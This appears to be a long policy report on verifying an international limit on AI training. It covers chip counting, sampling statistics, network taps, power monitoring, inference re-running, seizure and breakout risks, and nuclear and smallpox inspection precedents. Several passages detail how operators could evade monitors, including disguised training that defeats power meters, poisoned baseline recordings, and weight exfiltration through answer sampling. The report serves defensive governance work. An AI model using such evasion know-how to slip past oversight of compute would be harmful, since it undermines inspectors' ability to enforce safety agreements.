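Tracking chip sales helps much less with chips that dropped out of the records before tracking began. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring data center construction as well, which seems right because the two methods have different weaknesses. Monitoring construction might reveal chips that smugglers bought years ago, while sales records might reveal chips in a building that looks like a supermarket.

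Consolidation reduces the number of declared sites to inspect, but not the number of buildings where somebody could hide chips. If a country moved a million chips from 20,000 small sites into 100 large facilities, somebody who kept back 1,000 could still put them in any building with enough power and ordinary chillers. The move would also leave thousands of empty server rooms that already have both, though inspectors would know to check those first.

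Consolidation gives inspectors a count to compare with the sales records. If the records show that small owners had a million chips and only 990,000 arrive at the new facilities, inspectors know that 10,000 are missing and which owners to question. But a 1 percent error in the records could hide the same number.

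## Inspecting and securing a declared data center for years

Once a country has declared a data center, inspectors have to count its chips and then keep checking what the chips do for as long as the agreement lasts. Suppose a cloud company declares a facility with 50,000 H100s, which it uses to run existing AI models for customers. The chips would cost about $1.55 billion at 2025 prices, draw about 50 MW, and fill 1,600 racks of up to 32 chips each. The agreement limits training to 10²⁴ FLOP, as the draft US–China agreement does. At the speed that draft assumes, the facility could reach the limit in under six hours, so a visit every few months would be almost useless.

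In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs special monitoring hardware in each data center and a separate data center that both sides have checked and trust. The early steps are much easier than the later ones.

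### The first inspection

Inspectors could carry out the first inspection with existing technology. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a chip register and physical counts would take less than a year to set up, and joint monitoring of the gates less than two. An inspection based on their plan could go like this:

1. The operator hands over a floor plan and the serial number of every chip, listed by rack.
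2. Inspectors take up positions at the exits, so that nobody can carry chips in or out during the count.
3. They open racks, count the chips and compare the serial numbers with the list.
4. They close each rack with a numbered seal that breaks visibly if anyone opens it.
5. They install cameras that film the racks and network switches, and start checking everything that passes through the gates.

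An operator could put copied labels on cheap or broken chips and keep the real chips elsewhere. Inspectors can test for this by giving a chip a hard calculation and timing the answer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes tests that use large matrix multiplications to keep both the chip's arithmetic units and its memory busy. An ordinary processor, a small graphics card or a remote cloud service would have trouble answering as fast as the real chip.

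Chips are harder to detect at a facility's gates than missiles are. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile. An AI chip fits in a backpack, so inspectors would also have to search people and parcels.

### How many racks inspectors must open

If a share *p* of the racks is falsely declared and inspectors open *k* racks at random, the chance *P* that they find at least one false entry is approximately

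*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For *p* = 1 percent and *P* = 95 percent, this gives

*k* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1,

so inspectors must open 299 racks. The formula assumes a very large building. In a building with exactly 1,600 racks, each honest rack they open leaves fewer racks where a false one could be, and 272 are enough.

The table uses the exact calculation. It shows how long the chips listed for a false rack would need to reach the training limit, assuming they are really somewhere else.

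| Falsely declared racks | Missing chips | Racks to open for a 95% chance | Time for the missing chips to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 (10%) | 5,000 | 29 | 2.3 days |
| 80 (5%) | 2,500 | 58 | 4.7 days |
| 16 (1%) | 500 | 272 | 23 days |
| 1 | about 31 | 1,520 | about a year |

Sampling is very good at catching large lies but poor at catching small ones. If a pair of inspectors needs half an hour per rack, ten pairs could check all 1,600 racks in ten working days, compared with less than two days for the sample of 272. For a $1.55 billion facility, the full count is clearly worth the extra time at the first inspection.

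Sampling is more useful afterwards. If 1 percent of racks are falsely declared, inspectors who open 25 random racks a month have about a 95 percent chance of finding one within a year. That is too slow on its own, since 500 missing chips need only 23 days, so seals and cameras have to cover the time between checks. Inspectors should also pick the racks at random on the spot, so the operator can't prepare them.

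### Six layers of checks

A correct count shows only that the chips are in the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of verification to check how a country uses them. Any one layer, if fully developed, could in principle verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Records of each chip's own activity | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
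| Network taps | Evidence of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Measurements, such as power use, to compare with declared work | Needs a separate trusted cluster for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
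| National intelligence | Secretly collected evidence | Other countries can't easily check it |

The last three need little new technology. Regular private interviews would be cheap in a data center with a few hundred employees, and inspectors could begin them in the first week. According to the working paper, a determined state will probably be able to get around the technical layers until there has been substantial research on them. On-chip mechanisms are still mostly at the research stage, so the facility would have to rely on devices outside the chips.

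### Limits on data flow between groups of chips

Training a large model takes far more communication between chips than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to block training while still allowing a facility to answer questions. They would divide the facility into *pods* of 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links between pods. Their hypothetical facility would have about 390 pods.

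One example is Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained on groups of 128 H100s. Every 6.2 seconds, each group would send the others about 812 GB of gradients (the corrections that training makes to the model) and receive the same amount. That comes to 131 GB per second in each direction. A group that only processes text for users needs at most about 85 KB per second, or 1.5 million times less.

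Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheating operator would compress the gradients 100-fold and exchange them 100 times less often than in ordinary training, which would reduce the bandwidth needed to 13.1 MB per second. To slow even this version about 100-fold, they suggest a limit of 125 KB per second (1 megabit per second). The operator could instead split one huge model across pods, with a few layers in each. In their example, this method would process 12.5 tokens per second, and even a 100-fold improvement would leave it about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

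The method puts very few secrets at risk because inspectors look at cables and switches and don't need to see any code. Cameras confirm that nobody changes the cables or switches. Each pod might also need a metal enclosure to block radio signals, because a hidden wireless link as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for training.

Customers would notice the limit, though, because it leaves too little capacity for images or video, and loading Llama 3.1 into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose opening a faster link occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours, and inspectors would need to check what passes through it. The approach requires only small changes to existing equipment. The limit is illustrative and based on 2024 training methods.

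An isolated pod can also do more computation by running for longer, as can a cluster kept under a size cap. At the draft's assumed speed, 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 91 days and 10²⁶ FLOP in 25 years. Slow links are therefore a strong defense against the largest training runs, but inspectors enforcing the draft's limit would also have to check what happens inside each pod.

### Network taps at the edge of the building

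A *network tap* copies or records the data passing through a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed one for the links between a data center and the outside world. It works as follows:

1. The tap computes a *hash* of each message, a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the message.
2. It sends the hashes to the inspectors, and the operator keeps the messages.
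3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random and ask for the matching messages.
4. The operator sends those messages to a secure cluster, which checks that they match the hashes and that the declared work really produced them.

An operator could try to smuggle results out in unused parts of a message's address information or in the timing between messages. The device therefore overwrites those parts with random numbers that both sides help generate, and forwards the messages with new timing. The operator can watch the inspectors' line through an optical splitter, a passive piece of glass, to confirm that only hashes leave. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side made.

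The number of messages to check doesn't depend on how much traffic there is. By the same formula as for the racks, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator who misreports one message in a thousand.

The main burden on the operator is storage. If each of the 50,000 chips produced 60 tokens a second, and each token came with 200 bytes of overhead, the operator would have to store about 52 terabytes a day before compression. This archive of customers' conversations would be a target for thieves.

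Taps at the edge of the building make it hard to get the results of forbidden work out, but they don't stop the work itself. That protection is less reassuring if the host government plans to take over the building later. As of June 2026, the device existed only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost roughly what a small team of engineers costs for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. That is far less than the price of the chips, but it doesn't include equipping a full-size data center.

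### What power measurements can show

Power meters are attractive because inspectors can clamp them onto a cable without trusting any of the operator's hardware. But later measurements suggest that Wasil and colleagues were too optimistic in 2024 when they expected inspectors to be able to turn a data center's energy use into a reasonable estimate of its total FLOP.

The energy cost of an operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose honest versions of a declared job use between 80 and 100 megawatt-hours. A cheating operator can run the job for 80 and spend the other 20 on hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, express the energy limit on hidden operations as

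*C*_hidden ≤ [(*r*_high − *r*_low) *C*_declared + Δ*E*] / *r*_hidden.

Here *C* is a number of operations and *r* is the energy per operation. Δ*E* is the uncertainty about energy not used for computing, such as power for fans. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

In their measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, the meter at worst couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A cheating schedule they built hid at least 41 percent. With the tightest extra restrictions, including re-running the declared work under observed conditions, the amount the meter couldn't rule out fell to 5.9 percent. If the same share applied to 50,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, the hidden work could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about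 four days.

Meters are much better at recognizing the kind of work. Training alternates between heavy computing and communication about once a second, and this rhythm shows up in the power supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that read a whole data center's power at least twice a second. It detected at least 96 percent of training runs that nobody tried to hide, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate for each five-minute observation.

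Only one of the eight disguises tested defeated the meter, by sharply varying the amount of work in each step. The strongest version hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93 to 267 percent more computing. However, the simulated training run took up 90 percent of the data center's computing load. A run on 500 of the 50,000 chips would produce a much fainter rhythm, so inspectors would also need meters on individual racks.

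Tests on real hardware have been small. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used electrical current readings from an H200 GPU to tell training apart from other work with 97 percent accuracy. Their method learned from examples of training, and it was less accurate on some disguises that weren't among those examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only permitted work on one H200 and flagged anything that looked different. This method detected all 188 test episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds.

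It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but if that rate held, 50,000 chips would produce about 5,700 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would need a far lower rate, or a way to combine the readings from many chips.

The recordings of permitted work are also a weak point. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed every sample from one of the disguised training runs and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Testing it on undisguised training didn't reveal the problem, because it still flagged those runs. Inspectors would need complete control of the chips while they made the recordings.

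More detailed measurements also put more secrets at risk. Researchers have recovered the design of AI models from the magnetic signals that chips give off. A meter on the building's main power supply should reveal much less than a probe on every chip. That is a reason to start with the meter, although it is slower, and add probes only where its readings look odd.

### Re-running declared work

The most informative check is to repeat some of the data center's work. The operator keeps a log of every job, including its code, data and chip-hours. Inspectors choose jobs at random and rerun them, in whole or in part, in a cluster that both sides trust. If the results match and the logged jobs account for nearly all the available chip-hours, few chip-hours remain for forbidden work.

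This check reveals exactly what the operator ran, but it requires the model's weights and code. Scher and Thiergart compare the sensitivity of this information, in some possible futures, to that of the locations of nuclear weapons. The trusted cluster should therefore report only whether a job matched its description and followed the rules. Re-running 1 percent of the facility's work as fast as it came in would take about 500 chips of the same kind, which could stay in one guarded room with locks from both parties and no outside connection.

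Rerunning a job doesn't always give an identical answer, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. An operator could hide information in these small differences. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) works out how much variation is legitimate and tests a method on models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. The method already works on these modest open models, but the mutually trusted cluster is still only a proposal, and negotiating it may be harder than building it.

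### Chips that are supposed to be off

Proving that a chip is off is much easier than proving what it computed. A full rack of H100s draws roughly 30 kilowatts, so a trusted meter on its supply cable would show at once if somebody switched the rack on. Inspectors can disconnect the cable, then seal the socket and keep a camera on the seal. This exposes no secrets and needs only ordinary equipment.

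The operator might want to keep some chips idle but ready in case demand rises. Inspectors could send these chips timed challenges, since a chip that was secretly doing other work should answer late. But the challenge runs on hardware the operator controls, so an unplugged rack is better evidence that the chips are idle.

### Ten years of repairs and replacements

If 5 percent of the chips failed each year, staff would remove about seven a day, or 2,500 a year. If every removal needed the 14 days' notice that the draft US–China agreement requires for transfers, about 96 failed chips would be waiting at any time. Some might still work or be easy to repair. The simplest solution is a sealed storeroom inside the monitored area, where staff exchange failed chips for registered spares on camera. Inspectors could then supervise the destruction of the failed chips once a month.

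Routine upgrades are a bigger problem. If the company replaces every chip in the fourth and eighth years, 100,000 old chips leave their racks during the decade, and inspectors have to track each one until it is destroyed or reaches another declared facility. A smuggler would probably act during one of these replacements, when trucks arrive constantly and inspectors have to check about 18 racks a day to get through 1,600 in three months.

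Newer chips also make the same building more dangerous. If computing per watt keeps improving 1.6-fold a year, the facility could match about 2.1 million H100s by its eighth year without using more electricity. It could then reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight minutes. An agreement that lasts for decades would have to limit upgrades or make its checks much faster.

Each new generation of chips, and often each new model, would make the old power recordings useless. Inspectors would have to make new recordings and recalculate the limits on data flow. They would also have to replace their own meters, taps and cameras as these wore out. The operator would reasonably worry that a new camera contained a hidden transmitter, while the inspectors would worry that the operator's technicians had altered it. As with guarantee processors, the two sides could take apart a few randomly chosen devices before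 the inspectors installed the rest.

Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people. Six posts, covering the gates, the loading dock, the control room and patrols, would need 30. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would cost $6 million a year. Over ten years, that adds up to about 4 percent of the original price of the chips. These staffing figures are invented, but even three times the cost would be small compared with the value of the facility. Rotating inspectors regularly would make it harder for the operator to befriend or bribe them, and pairing inspectors from rival countries would force a briber to win over both.

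### When remote monitoring is enough

Inspectors can leave a data center if they could detect a violation and return before it did much harm. Under the draft agreement, 50,000 H100s could reach the training limit in 5.6 hours, so the draft's 12-hour target for reaching a site is too slow for a facility this large. Someone has to be on site already, or the monitoring system must be able to cut the power by itself.

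A higher training limit would make remote monitoring more practical. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the same chips would need 23 days to reach the limit, so inspectors could arrive from another continent in time after an alarm. Slow links between pods would also help, because an operator would have to rewire the building on camera before using all the chips together. Remote monitoring would work best for racks that are switched off. A sensible plan would keep permanent staff for the first few years and during every upgrade, then reduce their number if the sensors proved reliable.

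### Theft, insiders and outages

If many owners keep their chips in one building, their models will be there too, so one corrupt technician might be able to steal from dozens of companies. Inspectors could also be spies. The draft agreement forbids them to remove storage devices or data from a facility where they are reviewing a training run, and the same rule would make sense at every facility they inspect.

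A thief could also hide pieces of a model in its answers to ordinary users. Checking a sample of the answers by re-running them slows this theft. According to *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), a new version of the check caught some attacks quickly on all four models tested. Within the first 250 responses, it missed others that leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token.

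If the facility produces 3 million tokens a second, the thief receives 1 percent of them, and each of those leaks 0.03 bits, stealing a copy of Llama 3.1 compressed to one bit per parameter would take about 14 years. At the same rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in less than a second. The checks therefore protect large models reasonably well, but the operator has to keep small secrets away from the machines that answer users.

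Outages would also matter more after consolidation. A hospital that had given up its own server would lose access to its AI tools whenever the shared facility lost power. Owners could reserve capacity at a second declared facility, which would cost money but add no new sites to inspect.

### Military attacks in 2026

Data centers became military targets in 2026, when Iran attacked American data centers in the Gulf with drones the day after the United States and Israel launched their first strikes on Iran. According to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), damaged Amazon facilities in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that some customers permanently lost data.

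In September, Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers disrupted internet access for 100,000 households, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). Ukraine retaliated in October by knocking out three data centers owned by the Russian internet company Yandex (Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*). One target, in Kaluga, was a 63 MW site, slightly larger than the imagined facility. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that the attack took several parts of the Kaluga site offline.

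These attacks are the best argument against putting too many chips in one place. Drones can disable a large data center, but they would have great trouble destroying the same chips scattered across 200 offices. Dividing the chips among several large facilities would reduce the loss from any one strike and still leave few sites to inspect, though it wouldn't help much against an enemy able to hit three data centers in quick succession.

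An attack would also make the inspectors' count unreliable. If a strike destroyed 160 racks, the operator could report all 5,000 chips lost and secretly recover 500, enough to complete a forbidden training run in 23 days. Inspectors would need to get into the ruins quickly, and any chip they couldn't identify would have to stay on the register as working.

### Seizure, breakout and withdrawal

The most serious risk comes from the host government, which can expel the inspectors and keep the building. It would then have 50,000 working chips with power and cooling, plus every model stored there. Slow links between pods would limit it only briefly, because its engineers could install faster equipment. Scher and Thiergart accept that a country could easily undo these limits if its policy changed.

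How dangerous this would be depends on what the government wants to train. It could exceed the draft's training limit the same day. Repeating Grok 4's training run would take more than nine months at 40 percent of the chips' 16-bit speed, so other countries would have time to respond. But a government that seized ten such facilities and connected them could repeat the run in about a month.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a production cap and strict rules on chipmaking equipment. These would limit what a country could gain by withdrawing, but they would not remove the chips it already has. Advance notice of withdrawal would help other countries only if inspectors stayed during the notice period and the departing country shipped out or destroyed its chips before the period ended.

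The draft addresses breakout by gathering chips in a few known places, where they are easier to watch and disable. If a member kept violating the agreement, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its work by other means. The drafters hope that a credible threat to disable the chips would discourage a government from attempting breakout. They also expect that others could shut down a data center without much harm to people nearby, so they don't require sites to be far from cities.

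The 2026 attacks support part of this argument. If a few drones can keep a commercial data center mostly offline for six months, a coalition could probably stop a seized facility before it completed a training run as large as Grok 4's. But most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, and few governments would bomb a nuclear-armed country over a training run. The threat would be much less credible against the United States or China. The other side would have to rely on early warning and on keeping enough chips of its own to respond.

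Ease of guarding is a stronger argument for gathering chips in one place than ease of bombing. A single fenced site is much easier to guard than 200 offices, and inspectors inside can cut the power to every chip within minutes of an alarm, as long as the host government lets them reach the switch.

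## Nuclear safeguards and smallpox stocks as precedents

Nobody has yet inspected a data center under a treaty, but international bodies have monitored nuclear material and the smallpox virus at declared sites for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, and the World Health Organization (WHO) oversees the two laboratories allowed to keep the smallpox virus.

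### What nuclear inspection costs

The IAEA calls its checks *safeguards*. In 2023 it applied them at 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to its summary for that year. Its staff made 3,136 visits and spent 14,302 days in the field. The safeguards department had 848 staff, a regular budget of €162 million, and €28 million in extra contributions. In 2024 the IAEA made over 3,150 visits to more than 1,380 places, according to its annual report.

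The regular budget for 2023 comes to about €119,000 per site, or €139,000 with the extra contributions. The average site had 2.3 visits and 10.5 days of inspectors' time that year. According to a 2022 IAEA bulletin, only about 275 of the staff were inspectors who regularly traveled to sites, or about one for every five sites.

These figures are encouraging for consolidation, but a large data center would cost far more to monitor than a nuclear site. Under the invented staffing figures used earlier, a 30-person team at a site with 50,000 H100s would cost $6 million a year, about 47 times what the IAEA spends on an average nuclear site. The IAEA's whole regular safeguards budget, roughly $175 million, would pay for such teams at only 29 data centers.

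The difference comes from how quickly a cheater could do harm. The IAEA generally aims to detect missing plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, missing spent fuel within three months, and missing low-enriched uranium within a year. Those 50,000 chips could exceed the draft US–China agreement's training limit in under six hours.

The IAEA's workload has also grown slowly. An IAEA fact sheet from ANS, the American Nuclear Society, gives figures that match the agency's work in 2018:

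| | 2018 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities and other locations | 1,314 | 1,367 | +4% |
| Nuclear material, in significant quantities | 212,814 | 235,939 | +11% |
| Visits | 3,011 | 3,136 | +4% |
| Days in the field | 13,612 | 14,302 | +5% |
| Facilities monitored remotely | 137 | 165 | +20% |

A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one nuclear bomb. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Nuclear material grew by 11 percent in five years, while AI computing power would increase almost 100-fold over the same period if it grew 2.5-fold a year. Gathering chips into large facilities would limit the number of sites, but inspectors would still have far more equipment to check.

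Even slow growth has strained the agency. IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a rising workload, tight budgets and a growing reliance on outside contributions for new methods and equipment. The United States and China together owe 45 percent of the IAEA's annual budget, and both have increasingly paid late, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that without significant payments soon, the agency could not meet its legal obligations.

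A body that monitored American and Chinese data centers would probably depend on the two countries' governments for money. Either government could weaken the inspections by paying late, without expelling any inspectors. The parties could reduce this risk by paying several years' costs into a fund before the agreement took effect.

### Accounts, seals and cameras

Nuclear inspectors begin with the operator's accounts, much as an auditor does. Over a given period, the material unaccounted for is

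*MUF* = *B* + *I* − *O* − *E*,

where *B* is the amount at the beginning, *I* is what came in, *O* is what went out, and *E* is the amount measured at the end. If a plant starts with 1,000 kg, receives 500 kg and ships 450 kg, it should have 1,050 kg left. If inspectors measure 1,047 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

A shortfall in the accounts doesn't necessarily mean anyone stole material. Powders and liquids stick to pipes, and every measurement has some error. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium from spent fuel each year, a 1 percent uncertainty in its accounts amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. By the usual statistics, a loss would have to reach about 260 kg for a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it. Inspectors at such a plant therefore can't rely on annual accounts alone.

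AI chips are much easier to account for because each one is a separate item with a serial number. If a facility should have 50,000 chips and inspectors count 49,999, one is missing. Inspectors still have to check that the chips are genuine, but they don't face a measurement error that grows with the size of the facility. Chips are more like the sealed fuel assemblies in an ordinary reactor, which inspectors can count one by one.

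Between visits, seals and cameras preserve what the IAEA calls *continuity of knowledge*. If inspectors count the material in a container, seal the container, and find the seal intact a year later, they don't need to open it again. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* explains that inspectors return regularly to check the seals, collect the recordings, and compare what they find with the state's declarations. In 2023 the agency verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 cameras.

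The equipment has improved a lot. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a new seal that inspectors can verify on the spot, so fewer seals have to be sent back to Vienna. A laser system can detect anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal every cask inside it. This illustrates the case for consolidation on a small scale, since one boundary replaces many seals. Software now helps review camera footage. The agency's digital cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems were available more than 99.9 percent of the time.

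Equipment like this is expensive to maintain for decades. In mid-2025, the safeguards department was using about 55,600 items that had cost over €259 million. It expects that from the late 2020s, replacing them will cost more than contributions at past levels would cover. A budget for data center inspections should include replacement equipment from the start.

The IAEA has less experience tracking moving objects. Its 2026 list of priorities for outside support includes securely tracking the location of nuclear transport casks without an inspector present. Casks are larger and fewer than AI chips, so nuclear safeguards are a much stronger precedent for monitoring declared sites than for tracking millions of separate objects.

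### Iraq's undeclared program

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile, in other buildings at the same center, Iraqi scientists were working on enriching uranium for a bomb, and the government was building secret enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat.

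The inspectors did their routine work properly. They checked declared material at agreed points, and the fuel they came to see was there. The agency had a legal right to request special inspections elsewhere, but it rarely did and had little information about where to look.

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying calutrons, machines that use magnets to separate uranium isotopes, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the next month that it had an enrichment program. Years of successful inspections had missed the program, and inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq lost the war and other governments provided intelligence.

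Iraq had also planned a breakout using declared material that inspectors had counted correctly. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from the safeguarded reactor fuel and make a bomb before inspectors could respond. Allied bombing interrupted the work in January 1991, and the IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

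In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the model *Additional Protocol*, an agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples from surfaces to look for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. The protocol calls these visits *complementary access*.

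Inspectors use complementary access sparingly. They made 183 such visits in 2018, up from 140 the year before, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. That was about 6 percent of their field visits and an average of 1.4 for each of the 134 states with a protocol. The draft US–China agreement's limit of 20 challenge inspections per country per year is much higher than that average, although challenge inspections would respond to suspicion, while many complementary access visits are routine.

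The protocol fixed the legal weakness that Iraq had exploited, but only in states that accept it. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force. Syria did not have one when Israel bombed a building in its desert in 2007. The IAEA concluded four years later that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared.

Even with the protocol, the IAEA finds it hard to rule out secret work. In 2024, 137 states had both a protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. A year later, it reached the broader conclusion for 75 states again and was still evaluating 63, according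 to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

These results show that it takes much more evidence to establish that nothing is hidden than to check a declared stock. They don't mean that 63 states are hiding something.

The precedent is weakest for the United States and China, the two countries that the draft AI agreement depends on most. Both are among the five states that the NPT recognizes as having nuclear weapons, so they don't have to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. They accept inspections voluntarily at selected facilities, and their agreements allow them to withdraw material from safeguards. The IAEA therefore has no experience in either country of the complete accounting that the draft would require for large AI clusters.

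### When a declared holder shuts the gate

Iran provides examples of both undeclared nuclear work and a stock that inspectors know well. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) covers three undeclared locations that the agency judged to have been part of a structured nuclear program until the early 2000s. More than twenty years later, Iran had still not credibly explained the material and activities there. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 and applied it for some periods, but never brought it into force.

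Inspectors had much better information about Iran's declared uranium. They estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. At 60 percent, that stock would contain about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

The inspectors then lost access to the damaged sites. Grossi told the IAEA's board in June 2026 that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the material there. It had stopped all field work in Iran in February because of renewed fighting, and had since made only one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant.

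An interim peace accord that month was supposed to let inspectors back in, although Iranian officials disputed this. The inspectors would first check whether their seals were intact and whether any material was missing, according to Kelly's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). Iran hadn't told them how much of the uranium had survived or where it was. But by September, inspectors had gone six months with almost no access to Iran's nuclear facilities, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026).

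Because the records were good, the loss of access was obvious and other governments knew how much material to worry about, but the records didn't enable anyone to recover it. The same would be true if a government closed its data centers to inspectors, except that it could start using the chips immediately. To make a bomb from its stock, Iran would have to enrich the uranium further or build a less efficient weapon.

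Remote equipment can sometimes help when inspectors have trouble reaching a site. During the war in Ukraine, cameras, seals and unattended sensors helped the IAEA keep track of nuclear material at such sites. But Ukraine's government wanted the monitoring to continue, and a host country that wanted it to end could cut the connection.

### From about 75 smallpox laboratories to two

Smallpox killed about 30 percent of the people who caught its more severe form. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. The main remaining danger was that the virus would escape from a laboratory or someone would release it deliberately.

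About 75 laboratories were known to hold the smallpox virus in the mid-1970s. The WHO asked them to destroy their samples or transfer them to a few secure laboratories. It couldn't force them to comply, but most had little use for the virus once the disease was disappearing.

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England, caught the disease. She died the following month. The accident made the danger of keeping smallpox samples hard to ignore. The remaining holders outside the two approved countries gave up their samples over the next few years, and South Africa destroyed the last of these collections in December 1983.

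The remaining stocks were at the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta and a research institute in Moscow. In 1994 Russia moved its collection to Vector, a state laboratory near Novosibirsk. WHO teams inspect the CDC and Vector about every two years. They examine the sealed laboratories, security, staff training, sample records and emergency plans, and the WHO publishes their reports. A WHO committee reviews proposals for research with the live virus. No laboratory other than these two may hold more than 20 percent of the virus's genome.

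Because there are only two sites, the WHO can send a team of specialists to examine each one in detail. But the teams mainly check whether the declared virus is safe from accidents and theft. They have no mandate to search the rest of Russia or the United States for other samples.

### The Soviet weapons program and the forgotten vials

The Soviet Union, one of the two declared holders, committed the most serious violation. It had proposed the worldwide eradication campaign in 1958 and donated large amounts of vaccine, but its military was also making smallpox into a weapon, with a production site at Zagorsk, northeast of Moscow. The country had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such work but has no inspectors.

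Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet program who left for the United States in 1992, later wrote that the military had kept a smallpox stockpile of 20 tons. That figure rests largely on his account, but there is other evidence of the program. A former Soviet general, Pyotr Burgasov, said an open-air weapons test had caused a smallpox outbreak in the city of Aralsk in 1971.

The WHO had reduced the official list of smallpox stocks to two laboratories, but the list never included a military stock that was probably far larger than either collection. More frequent inspections of the declared collection in Moscow would not have revealed the work at Zagorsk. Vector had worked on smallpox weapons before it became Russia's declared repository. A government's willingness to declare and protect one stock was poor evidence that it had no others.

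Undeclared stocks can also survive when nobody intends to cheat. On July 1, 2014, staff clearing a cold-storage room at a Food and Drug Administration laboratory on the National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda, Maryland, found boxes containing 327 vials of biological material. Six vials contained smallpox virus, apparently from 1954, and CDC tests showed that the virus in two of them could still grow. The CDC destroyed the vials in February 2015 with WHO observers present.

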